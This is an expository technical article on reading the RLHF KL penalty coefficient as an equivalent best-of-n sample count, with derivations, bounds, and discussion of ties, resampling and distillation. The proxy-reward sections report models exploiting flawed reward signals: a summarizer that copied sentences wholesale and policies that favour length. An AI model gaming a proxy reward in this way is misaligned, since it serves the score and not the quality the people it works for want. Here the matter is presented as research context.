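# Interpreting the KL penalty coefficient as an equivalent number of samples

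## Proxy rewards, KL penalties and best-of-n sampling

The KL penalty coefficient is a number that developers set when they train a language model to score well on a reward. It determines how much extra reward must accompany each unit of divergence from the original model. This is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions, measured here in nats. Most such training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the sort of answer people chose. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the KL penalty as the most popular restraint on this training as of 2026.

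The KL penalty coefficient is usually written β, and published values include 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. A reader cannot tell from the value alone how strongly the training optimized the reward. Best-of-n sampling optimizes the same reward by drawing n answers from the original model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Its setting, n, is easier to interpret because it is the number of answers drawn.

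### Policies and learned rewards

In this literature, a policy is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over the possible responses y to a given prompt. The reference policy is the model before optimization, usually one already fine-tuned on human-written examples.

The reward normally comes from a second model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labelers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They used these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each summary a score. The difference between two summaries' scores is the predicted log odds that a labeler would choose the first, so a lead of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. They then kept the reward model fixed and raised the average score with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps.

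That number is an imperfect proxy for quality, because the reward model has limited capacity and has seen only a modest set of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. The comparisons can also be inaccurate measures of quality. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), described a summarizer whose output labelers preferred to the human-written summaries of Reddit posts 96% of the time. It copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time, and the researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. It therefore helps to distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score that training raises, from the true reward, which is the quality that score stands in for. Because human judgments are expensive, experiments often use a larger "gold" reward model in place of the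 true reward.

Goodhart's law is an adage from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Answer length is a simple example. A longer summary covers more of the post, and people often prefer it, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to score longer summaries higher. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved summaries. When the edit shortened the text, other people chose the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training against such a score favours length, and length explained about a third of the larger trained policy's lead over a supervised model of the same size. A little selection on this score still picks out good summaries, but as selection increases, it picks out whatever the score overrates. Past some point, the true reward falls while the proxy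 keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) named this overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

### KL divergence in a two-outcome case

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a long one and a short one. The reference policy p gives the long one with probability 0.2. After training, the new policy q gives it with probability 0.6. The KL divergence K is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the log of the density ratio q(y)/p(y):

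K = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

K = 0.6 · log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.66 − 0.28 = 0.38 nats

K is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural; one nat is about 1.44 bits. K is zero when the two policies are identical. If the new policy always gave the long response, K would be log 5, or 1.61 nats, which is the maximum for any policy in this example that favours the long response.

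K is not symmetric, so it is not a true distance, although people call it one. Exchanging p and q for the same pair gives 0.33. The order determines which changes the penalty discourages most. K is an average over the new policy's own output, so it becomes large when the new policy often gives responses that were rare under the reference policy, and infinite if the reference policy could never have given them. Dropping a response that used to be common increases K much less.

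Real models have too many possible responses to list. Lambert explains that developers instead sample responses from the model in training, add up the token-by-token differences in log-probability between the two models for each response, and average over the samples.

### The penalized objective and the tilted policy

The objective that RLHF usually maximizes is

E[r(y)] − β · K

where r is the proxy reward and the expectation is over responses from the new policy. In code this amounts to subtracting β · log(q(y)/p(y)) from the reward of each response. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the term: it deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the output close to the kind of text on which they had trained the reward model. In one set of experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, where the model had to continue a book excerpt in a given style, it was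 also part of the task. Labelers there judged only the style, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form. For one prompt, write the objective as a single sum:

Σ q(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( q(y) / p(y) ) ] = −β · Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / [ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The product in square brackets on the right is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

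q_β(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β · log Z minus β times the KL divergence from q to q_β. The first term does not depend on q. The KL divergence is zero when q equals q_β and positive otherwise, so q_β is the unique optimum. This tilted policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β).

In the two-outcome case, suppose the long response earns 1 point and the short one 0. With β = 0.56, the factor exp(1/β) is about 6, so the odds of the long response rise from 1 to 4 to about 6 to 4. Its probability is then 0.6, which gives the policy with K = 0.38. If the long response earns 10 points instead and β stays the same, its odds exceed ten million to one and K rises to about 1.61, its maximum. Only the ratio r/β matters, so a coefficient quoted without the scale and spread of the reward is close to meaningless.

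The main runs in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used β = 0.05, with a reward in log-odds units. At the exact optimum, a one-point advantage in reward would multiply a summary's relative probability by exp(20), or nearly 500 million. Training may not reach that optimum. Using an artificial sentiment reward, Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained policies with an estimate of the tilted policy, which they made by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β). They found a significant gap after 2 million training samples, which longer training largely closed. At large K, drawing enough continuations for the estimate was impractical.

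Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the factor equals that probability, and the tilted policy is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. With β = 0.05, the factor is the probability to the twentieth power, as if the text had to pass twenty independent checks. This interpretation also explains why the penalty is needed, since without it the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β, and that it does not explain why reward grew roughly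 linearly with the square root of K during training in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

### A price or a budget

β is a price: each nat of divergence costs β points of reward, and the policy can go as far as the reward repays. A KL budget is a ceiling on K, with no charge below it. The two are mathematically close. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, which *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) applies to this problem, maximizing reward under a ceiling has the same solution as maximizing the penalized objective, provided the price is the one at which K just meets the ceiling.

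A fixed coefficient and a fixed KL budget give different results when the reward differs from what the developers expected. In the two-outcome case, multiplying the reward by ten raised K from 0.38 to 1.61 with the coefficient unchanged. A budget of 0.38 would have kept the long response at 60% whatever the reward's scale. This matters for an imperfect reward, because a response that the reward model greatly overrates can outweigh the penalty at almost any coefficient, and the penalty is meant to keep such responses out.

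It is also hard to choose β in practice. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different values of K, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore used a controller that compared the measured K with a target at each step and moved β up or down by at most 2%. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. The summarization runs kept β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes this kind of adjustment as common.

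A small KL budget does not by itself stop a policy from exploiting length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model, and found that models with smaller KL budgets extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length.

### Best-of-n and the habit of counting in nats

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score, without training the policy. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the reference policy. Every answer requires n generations, but the method can compete with reinforcement learning. For WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing question-answering model, best-of-64 did better than the reinforcement-learning version.

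Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward ranks the responses, so multiplying the reward by ten doesn't change which response it selects. In the two-outcome case, all four draws are short with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so best-of-4 selects the long response 59% of the time. This is almost exactly the policy that β = 0.56 gave when the reward for the long response was 1 point.

The idea that a penalty and a number of draws might be related predates RLHF. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), a theory of decision-makers with limited computing power, treats the prior as a supply of random samples. The agent accepts or rejects each sample, and better options are more likely to be accepted. The accepted samples follow the tilted distribution, and the number of draws needed depends on 1/β (the "inverse temperature" in that field). *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded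 rational decision-making with parametric priors* (2015) linked the average number of draws directly to KL. For a KL of K nats, the average is at least exp(K), so ten nats would take at least 22,000 draws on average.

The KL penalty came into sequence models from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying near a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used it to improve networks that generated melodies and drug-like molecules. They used the already trained network as the prior, partly because they did not fully trust hand-written rewards. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to large language models with rewards learned from people, and plotted reward against K to show how much reward a policy gained by moving further from the prior.

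Stiennon and colleagues put best-of-n on the same axis in an appendix. They wanted to know how far they could optimize various automatic measures of summary quality, and they used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, as a simple but inefficient optimizer. They note in a footnote that K can serve as a distance from the starting model, and that for best-of-n it is log n − (n−1)/n. This expression assumes rewards without ties, so it does not fit the two-outcome case. At equal average reward, labelers found best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good, but the PPO policy had a larger KL divergence from the reference policy.

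In April 2022, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao generalized the footnote in a note for OpenAI, *Measuring Goodhart's law*, where they used K to measure "how much optimization we have done". If one keeps drawing until a response falls in some chosen set, K is minus the log of the set's probability under the reference policy. For example, K is log 5 nats for a set with probability 1/5. They reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and that best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach the same K.

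The same note warned that "not all nats are equal", and Gao and colleagues reinforced the warning later that year. They treated KL as a resource, found that reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same effect, and advised against using it to compare the amount of optimization between methods. The unit has nevertheless stayed in use, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measures optimization effort as a KL budget relative to a reference policy.

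A number of samples n is easier to picture than a KL coefficient β. "Optimized about as hard as taking the best of 60,000 answers" is, if true, a much more informative description than "trained at β = 0.05". In the two-outcome case, we could read β = 0.56 as four samples. Can we do the same for a real language model, and would a limit such as "no harder than best-of-1,000" mean anything for safety?

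## How much KL best-of-n sampling uses

Stiennon and colleagues gave their formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling without deriving it. The derivation takes a few lines and shows which assumptions make the formula exact.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose no two responses have the same reward and each response has only a tiny probability. Best-of-n depends only on how responses rank, so we can replace each reward with its reward quantile u, the fraction of reference samples that score below it. For a sample from the reference policy, u is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, because a tenth of samples have u below 0.1, a fifth have u below 0.2, and so on.

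The best of n samples has a quantile of at most u only if all n samples do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating uⁿ gives the density of the winner's quantile:

n · u^(n−1)

The reference density is 1 at every quantile, so this expression is also the density ratio. With n = 4, the best response becomes 4 times as likely, a median response half as likely, and a response at the tenth percentile 1/250 as likely.

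K is the average of the log density ratio over the new policy's responses:

K = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du = log n + (n−1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log u du

Integration by parts gives −1/n for the last integral, so

K = log n − (n−1)/n

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains why K is close to log n for best-of-n. Best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution, and a policy that returned only the top 1/n would have a K of exactly log n. But for large n, there is about a 37% chance that none of the n samples falls in the top 1/n, in which case the selected sample comes from further down. This looser selection lowers K by almost one nat.

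The table gives K and the win rate for several values of n. The win rate is the chance that the chosen response has a higher reward than a fresh sample from the reference policy.

| n | K (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

For large n, K is close to log n − 1, and therefore

n ≈ exp(K + 1)

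This approximation always overestimates n by between one and two samples, which matters only when n is small. Doubling n adds about 0.69 nats, and each further nat multiplies n by e, or about 2.7. Twenty nats correspond to about 1.3 billion samples.

Researchers have often treated the formula as exact. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) estimated the KL divergence of its fine-tuned models from samples, but used the formula to get 3.17 nats for best-of-64. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) still used it to match n to a KL budget, explicitly assuming that independent samples almost surely have distinct rewards.

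### Why the formula is only an upper bound

A real model has a discrete set of responses, some of which can be quite probable. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula is then an upper bound on K, and that K can be far lower.

Their proof places the responses side by side on the line from 0 to 1, in order of reward, and gives each one a segment as long as its probability. Sampling from the reference policy is like dropping a point on the line at random and returning the response whose segment it hits. Best-of-n drops n points and returns the response under the rightmost. A response whose segment runs from a to b therefore has probability bⁿ − aⁿ, and its density ratio is

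(bⁿ − aⁿ) / (b − a)

This is the average of n·u^(n−1) over the segment. The formula instead uses a ratio that rises from the left end of the segment to the right, although the whole segment is one response. This variation adds to the formula's K without changing what the policy does. Because x·log x is convex, replacing the varying ratio with its average can only lower K.

In the two-outcome case, where the reference policy gives the long response with probability 0.2, best-of-4 raises that probability to 0.59. K is then 0.36 nats, but the formula overestimates it as 0.64 nats.

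Beirami and colleagues give an example in which the reference policy outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 has the higher reward. Best-of-n returns 0 only if every draw is 0, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the policy approaches one that always returns 1, and K approaches its upper limit of log 2, or 0.69 nats. After the first few draws, the sample almost always includes a 1, so further draws barely change K. The true K is 0.69 at both n = 10 and n = 1,000, but the formula gives 1.40 and 5.91.

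The proof assumes a finite number of responses, each with a different reward. Beirami and colleagues describe these assumptions as fairly non-restrictive. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, considers distinct rewards a strong assumption that does not usually hold in practice, and proves the bound without it. This second proof uses the data processing inequality, which states that applying the same procedure to samples from two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Mroueh starts with n random numbers drawn independently from a continuous distribution. The KL divergence of the largest number's distribution from that of a single number is exactly log n − (n−1)/n nats. Converting the numbers into rewards, and the rewards into responses, cannot increase this divergence, and leaves it unchanged if the conversion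 is reversible, which requires a continuous range of rewards and one response per reward.

The same argument bounds other measures of change, such as total variation, the largest change in the probability of any set of responses. For n = 64, total variation is at most 0.92, close to its maximum of 1, so 3.17 nats is enough to change almost everything the policy does on a prompt.

Ties matter because many rewards take only a few values. When responses tie, the relevant probability is that of the whole group with the same reward. Suppose the reward is 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy passes 20% of the time. If best-of-n chooses at random among tied programs, the problem reduces to the two-outcome case and K cannot exceed log 5, even if each individual program is extremely improbable.

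### When the gap is small

For distinct rewards, Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula exceeds the true K by at most

2n(n−1) · Σ p(y)²

where p is the reference policy. The sum is the probability that two independent samples are identical, so the bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n samples. If no response has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ. This guarantees a small gap only when n²δ is well below 1.

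The paper's conclusion gives a looser condition as a rough summary, saying that the gap is small when n times the chosen response's probability is well below 1. The proof does not establish this, but a simple calculation suggests it is the better guide. With 10,000 equally likely responses and n = 1,000, the proved upper bound on the gap is about 200 nats, but the actual gap is 0.0004 nats. When n times the probability of the highest-scoring response is well above 1, the gap grows roughly as the log of that product or faster, without limit.

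Long answers usually meet the looser condition easily. If a model writes 50 tokens, each with probability one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, and multiplying that by n is still negligible at n = 60,000. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) make this argument for treating the formula as nearly exact in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. The argument works well for summaries and essays under a reward with few ties, but it does not apply to prompts with one obvious answer.

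Beirami and colleagues tested such prompts with Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, at temperature 1. They chose four instructions, including "What is the capital of France?" and a request for three tips for staying healthy. The reward was the response's log-probability under the reference model. For the question about France, the formula was already loose at n near 20. That reward is highest for the most probable response, which makes the gap as large as it can be for a given prompt. The researchers also acknowledge that they picked the examples by hand. They saw similar trends when they rewarded short answers instead. If the highest-scoring answer has a probability of one half, K cannot exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 2.05 nats at n = 20.

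### Estimating the true value

To correct the formula, Beirami and colleagues proposed an estimator that needs only n and ε, the chosen response's probability under the reference policy:

(1−ε)ⁿ · [ log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n ] + [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] · log( [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] / ε )

The estimator treats the chosen response as if it were the highest-scoring one, occupying the segment from 1−ε to 1. The second term is the exact contribution of that segment, and the first term applies the continuous calculation to the rest of the line. At n = 20, the estimate is 2.05 nats for ε = 0.01, the same as the formula, and 0.69 nats for ε = 0.5. In practice one averages the estimate over many runs of best-of-n.

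If ε is the probability of the highest-scoring response, the expression is a proven upper bound on K, but nobody running best-of-n can be sure of having seen that response. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average over chosen responses is also an upper bound. This held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, but they have not proved it. They have proved that the estimate never exceeds the formula.

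The estimate can also vary widely between runs. In one constructed example, the highest-scoring of five responses had a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four shared the rest equally. K levelled off early, then rose again once n reached about 10,000 and the rare response began to appear. With a smaller n, most runs never sample that response.

Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). As n grows, its output approaches the tilted policy. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derived an upper bound on the K of soft best-of-n for rewards within a fixed range. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, found a tighter bound that needs no limit on the reward. Their bound is log n minus the entropy of the n selection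 probabilities, averaged over many sets of samples. It exceeds the K of the tilted policy by less than log 2. The paper also provides an estimate that is too low on average, so the two together bracket the true K.

In their test with eight possible outputs, K depended strongly on whether the high rewards went to common or rare outputs, which the earlier bound cannot account for. For ordinary best-of-n, however, the original formula is tighter. As β approaches zero, soft best-of-n almost always picks the top response, the entropy goes to zero, and the new upper estimate rises to log n, nearly one nat above the original formula.

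### The win-rate bound

The win rate of best-of-n against the reference policy is at most n/(n+1). Suppose we draw n+1 samples from the reference policy, use n of them for best-of-n, and compare the one it selects with the remaining sample. Each of the n+1 samples is equally likely to be the best, so the best is among the n used for best-of-n with probability n/(n+1).

Ties lower this win rate because each counts as half a win. In the coin example, best-of-n with a large n always returns 1. The reference policy also returns 1 half the time, so the win rate is 75%. Beirami and colleagues proved that the shortfall is at most (n−1)/2 times the probability that two samples are identical. Proving that the shortfall is small therefore requires only that nδ be small, rather than n²δ.

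The win rate rises slowly once n is large. Going from 64 samples to 1,000 adds 2.7 nats of KL and raises the win rate from 98.5% to 99.9%. These wins are measured by the same proxy reward used to select the samples, so true reward can fall even when the win rate is 99.9%.

### Resampling until a threshold

An alternative to best-of-n is to set a reward threshold and keep sampling until a response reaches it. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. Let w be the acceptance rate, the probability that a reference sample reaches the threshold. Every acceptable response becomes 1/w times as likely as before, which gives the relation that OpenAI stated for any chosen set of responses:

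K = log(1/w)

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) showed that when text must satisfy a strict constraint, sampling from the original model until an output satisfies it gives the smallest KL divergence from that model of any policy that always meets the constraint.

Resampling takes 1/w draws on average, or exp(K), which is the minimum that the earlier work on bounded rationality gave for a divergence of K nats. Best-of-n needs about e times as many, or exp(K+1), for the same K. For ten nats, resampling takes about 22,000 draws on average and best-of-n takes about 60,000.

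The difference arises because best-of-n has a density ratio of n only for the best response. The ratio falls as the quantile falls, which brings the average log ratio down to about log n − 1. Resampling gives every accepted response the full ratio of 1/w, so an average of n draws produces log n nats. Best-of-n would need about e times as many samples to reach the same KL. Resampling also stops as soon as it finds an acceptable response, while best-of-n always draws all n.

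Best-of-n has a slightly higher win rate than resampling at the same KL divergence. At 3.17 nats, best-of-64 wins 98.5% of the time, while resampling wins 97.9% with an average of 24 draws. If resampling also used 64 draws on average, its win rate would rise to 99.2% and its KL divergence to 4.16 nats. Beirami and colleagues therefore recommend resampling when computing power is the main constraint, and best-of-n when the aim is to stay close to the reference policy.

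Resampling takes a less predictable number of draws than best-of-n. About one time in twenty, it takes more than three times the average. A fixed threshold also gives a different w, and so a different K, on each prompt, whereas the formula for best-of-n gives the same K on every prompt. But K is easy to estimate without computing the probability of any response. If the sampler accepts a response on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate of K. Acceptance on the tenth draw gives 2.83 nats, and acceptance on the first gives zero.

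A softer threshold limits how much the policy's log loss can rise. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) analysed a filter that gives every text at least a minimum chance of being accepted, however badly it scores. With a minimum of 1%, no document becomes more than 100 times less likely, so the model's total log loss on any document rises by at most 4.6 nats, whatever its length.

### The direction of the error

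The formula gives an upper bound on K, so it can be used to enforce a safety limit. A developer who runs best-of-64 and reports 3.17 nats has moved the policy by at most that much. Beirami and colleagues suggest that compliance or risk-management teams could use the bound to guarantee that a deployed policy stays close to a safe reference policy. Published comparisons generally use the formula too, so they may overstate how much KL best-of-n uses. Correcting them could only strengthen the finding that reinforcement learning uses more KL for the same effect.

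Best-of-n uses less KL than the formula gives, so solving the formula for n from a measured K gives too few samples. In the two-outcome case, the policy that gives the long response 60% of the time has a K of 0.38 nats. The formula gives 2.8 samples for this K, but best-of-n needs about 4.1 to produce that policy. For the coin, no finite n reaches a K of log 2, but the formula gives about 4. An auditor who uses the formula to convert a measured K to a sample count could therefore understate how strongly training selected for reward, mainly on prompts with short answers or tied rewards.

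A limit on n also has to specify what counts as one sample. Blockwise best-of-n draws n candidates for the next few tokens, keeps the best, and repeats until the response is complete. Beirami and colleagues bound its K by the formula's value times the average number of blocks. With eight blocks, each the best of 16, K is at most 14.7 nats, which is the value the formula gives for the best of more than six million complete responses.

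## When a penalized policy and best-of-n are the same policy

Gui and colleagues place the optimal KL-penalized policy and best-of-n in a class of policies that multiply each response's reference probability by a non-decreasing function of its reward. For the KL-penalized policy, this function is exp(r/β)/Z. For best-of-n, it is n·u^(n−1), where u is the reward quantile, as long as rewards are distinct and each response is improbable. The two policies are identical when these functions agree for every response.

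### The reward that makes them equal

Suppose the reward is

r = b + s · log u

where b is the highest possible reward and s sets the scale. Then exp(r/β) is proportional to u^(s/β). A density over quantiles has to integrate to one, so the tilted policy's density is

(1 + s/β) · u^(s/β)

This is the best-of-n density with

n = 1 + s/β

With s = 1 and β = 0.1, the tilted policy is exactly best-of-11, and K is 1.49 nats. Halving β gives best-of-21.

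Balasundaram and Rameshwar proved in October 2026 that when rewards are distinct, the two policies coincide only if r is β(n−1)·log u plus a constant. This follows from taking logs of exp(r/β)/Z = n·u^(n−1), which must hold everywhere. A reward that makes the policies match at one n therefore makes them match at every n, with a different β for each.

Under such a reward, the distance below the maximum follows an exponential distribution with mean s. The median response scores 0.69s below the maximum, the top 1% of responses score within 0.01s of it, and the bottom 1% score at least 4.6s below it. Scores therefore vary much more among bad responses than among good ones. Nothing in the usual training of a reward model produces this shape. Even if it did, s could vary between prompts. With β = 0.05, the penalized policy would match best-of-21 on a prompt with s = 1 and best-of-5 on a prompt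 with s = 0.2.

An exact match also requires a continuous range of responses. Balasundaram and Rameshwar checked how much this matters by applying the same reward to d equally likely responses. When n is at least 4 and d is large, the KL divergence between the two policies is about n/(8(n−2)d²). With n = 10 and 100 responses, that is roughly 0.00002 nats, so the shape of the reward matters far more than the finite number of responses.

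### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Distillation avoids best-of-n's cost of n generations per answer by training a model to produce the best-of-n distribution directly. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, based a distillation method on the match between the two policies. Let v be the fraction of reference samples that score no higher than a given response, and u the fraction that score strictly below it. They showed that best-of-N is the optimum of the penalized objective with β = 1/(N−1) if the reward is

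log v + (1/(N−1)) · log( 1 + u/v + (u/v)² + … + (u/v)^(N−1) )

The second term corrects for the chance of drawing the same response more than once. When every response has a very low probability, u and v are almost equal and this term is nearly constant, so it has almost no effect on the optimum. The remaining term is the log of the quantile, with s = 1, so β = 1/(N−1) is the same relation as n = 1 + s/β.

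This result does not carry over to the original reward, for which best-of-N does not generally solve the penalized problem with β = 1/(N−1). *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) states that best-of-N is not the optimum of the usual objective. Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 for summarization, which the formula would convert to best-of-21. But their reward was in log-odds units, and its distribution need not resemble that of a log quantile.

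Every policy q that gives some probability to each reference response is the optimum of some penalized problem, because one can always choose the reward β·log(q/p). The *BOND* result is more informative because a single reward, log u, works for every N, and only the coefficient changes. A single reward no longer works when individual responses are probable. For a fair coin where 1 is the better outcome, the reward formula gives 0 a reward of −0.69 at any N, but it gives 1 a reward of 0.41 at N = 2 and 0.28 at N = 3.

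Amini and colleagues reached the same coefficient by another route. They trained a model to minimize its KL divergence from the best-of-N distribution, and showed that the negative of this divergence is at least

(N−1) · E[log u] − K

Dividing the bound by N−1 gives the penalized objective with reward log u and β = 1/(N−1). When responses are very improbable, the bound differs from the full objective only by a constant, so both have the same optimum. The optima differ for the coin. The worse outcome has u = 0, so log u is minus infinity and the bound's optimum always returns 1, whereas best-of-2 returns 1 three-quarters of the time.

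They tested the full objective on a GPT-2 model that wrote movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Among the fine-tuned models, theirs made up half of the Pareto front (the models that no other beat on both performance and KL), but best-of-N did better still.

Like best-of-n, both methods use only the ranking of the responses. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes their reward harder to exploit than an ordinary reward. Using only the ranking limits the effect of a single extremely high score, because no quantile can exceed 1, but a bad response that the reward model ranks near the top will still have a high quantile.

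Gui and colleagues' distillation method, BoNBoN, trains on the best and worst of n responses. Under the best-of-n policy, the log density ratio of the best response exceeds that of the worst by an average of

(n−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1))

For n = 8, the difference is 18.1 nats. Part of the training loss comes from IPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses and has its own KL coefficient. That coefficient must be 0.028 to reproduce the difference. In *BOND*, the coefficient for best-of-8 is 1/7, or about 0.14. Each value is correct for its own objective, so a coefficient from one method cannot be used in the other.

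Distillation can also be repeated. The best of N samples from a best-of-N policy has the same distribution as the best of N² samples from the reference policy, and M rounds give best-of-N^M. Sessa and colleagues used this to avoid estimating extreme quantiles, which is difficult with the 16 reference samples per prompt used in training. On news summarization, single-round runs with N = 4, 8 and 16 levelled off, while runs that repeatedly distilled best-of-2 or best-of-4 kept gaining reward. Both kinds of run had essentially the same trade-off between reward and KL. Ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would amount to best-of-1,024, so someone reading "n = 2" in the training settings would badly underestimate how much the policy had been optimized.

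### Pass/fail rewards

The uniqueness theorem assumes distinct rewards, so it does not cover programs that earn 1 for passing their tests and 0 for failing. With these rewards, tilting multiplies the probability of every passing program by one factor and of every failing program by another. Best-of-n does the same if it breaks ties at random. The two policies are therefore identical whenever their pass rates match, and every β has a matching n if n can be fractional.

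Let w be the reference policy's pass rate. Best-of-n fails only if all n programs fail, so it passes with probability 1 − (1−w)^n. Tilting multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). Setting the two pass rates equal gives

n = 1 + log Z / log( 1/(1−w) ), where Z = 1 − w + w · exp(1/β)

When w = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the odds of passing rise from 1:9 to about 7.4:9, so the pass rate is 45%. The matching n is about 5.7. Beirami and colleagues note that the best-of-n probabilities make sense for fractional n, although it is not obvious how to sample from them. With pass/fail rewards, we can sample from this policy by using best-of-6 70% of the time and best-of-5 the rest.

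The true K of this policy is 0.41 nats, but the formula log n − (n−1)/n gives 0.91 because it assumes no ties.

The matching n also depends on the difficulty of the prompt. The table keeps β at 0.5 and varies the reference pass rate.

| Reference pass rate | Pass rate after tilting | Matching n | True K (nats) | K from the formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 7.2 | 0.08 | 1.11 |
| 10% | 45% | 5.7 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
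| 50% | 88% | 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 1.8 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

As the reference pass rate approaches zero, n approaches exp(1/β), which is 7.4 here. A single coefficient therefore matches a best-of-n policy exactly on each prompt, but n varies from prompt to prompt.

With three or more reward levels, a match in one probability no longer fixes the others, and the two policies usually differ.

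### Long responses

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, found a more general kind of agreement for long responses. They assumed that a response has m tokens, that the model draws each token independently from the same distribution, and that the reward is a sum of token scores. They compared the tilted policy that uses δ nats of KL per token with best-of-n for

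n = exp(mδ)

As m grows, the KL divergence between these two policies, divided by m, goes to zero.

The reason is that both policies produce nearly the same token frequencies. In a response of m tokens, frequencies that diverge from the reference policy's by δ nats per token occur with probability of roughly exp(−mδ), so about exp(mδ) samples are just enough to find them. Best-of-n therefore picks the highest-reward frequencies within a limit on KL divergence set by n, and the tilted policy also maximizes reward under such a limit. In an example with three possible tokens and ten-token responses, Yang and colleagues found that the average frequencies from best-of-3 were already very close to the tilted policy's.

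Real language models do not draw tokens independently. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to Markov sequences, in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Their reward is a sum of scores for adjacent contexts. This form suits a repetition penalty, for example, but it cannot represent a reward model that gives a whole answer a lower score because its conclusion contradicts its opening.

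Both results require n to grow exponentially with response length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 50-token response needs about 150 samples and a 200-token response needs about 485 million. If n stays at 64, the KL per token shrinks towards zero as responses get longer. Any two policies with a fixed total KL from the reference policy therefore look similar to it, and to each other, when measured by KL per token.

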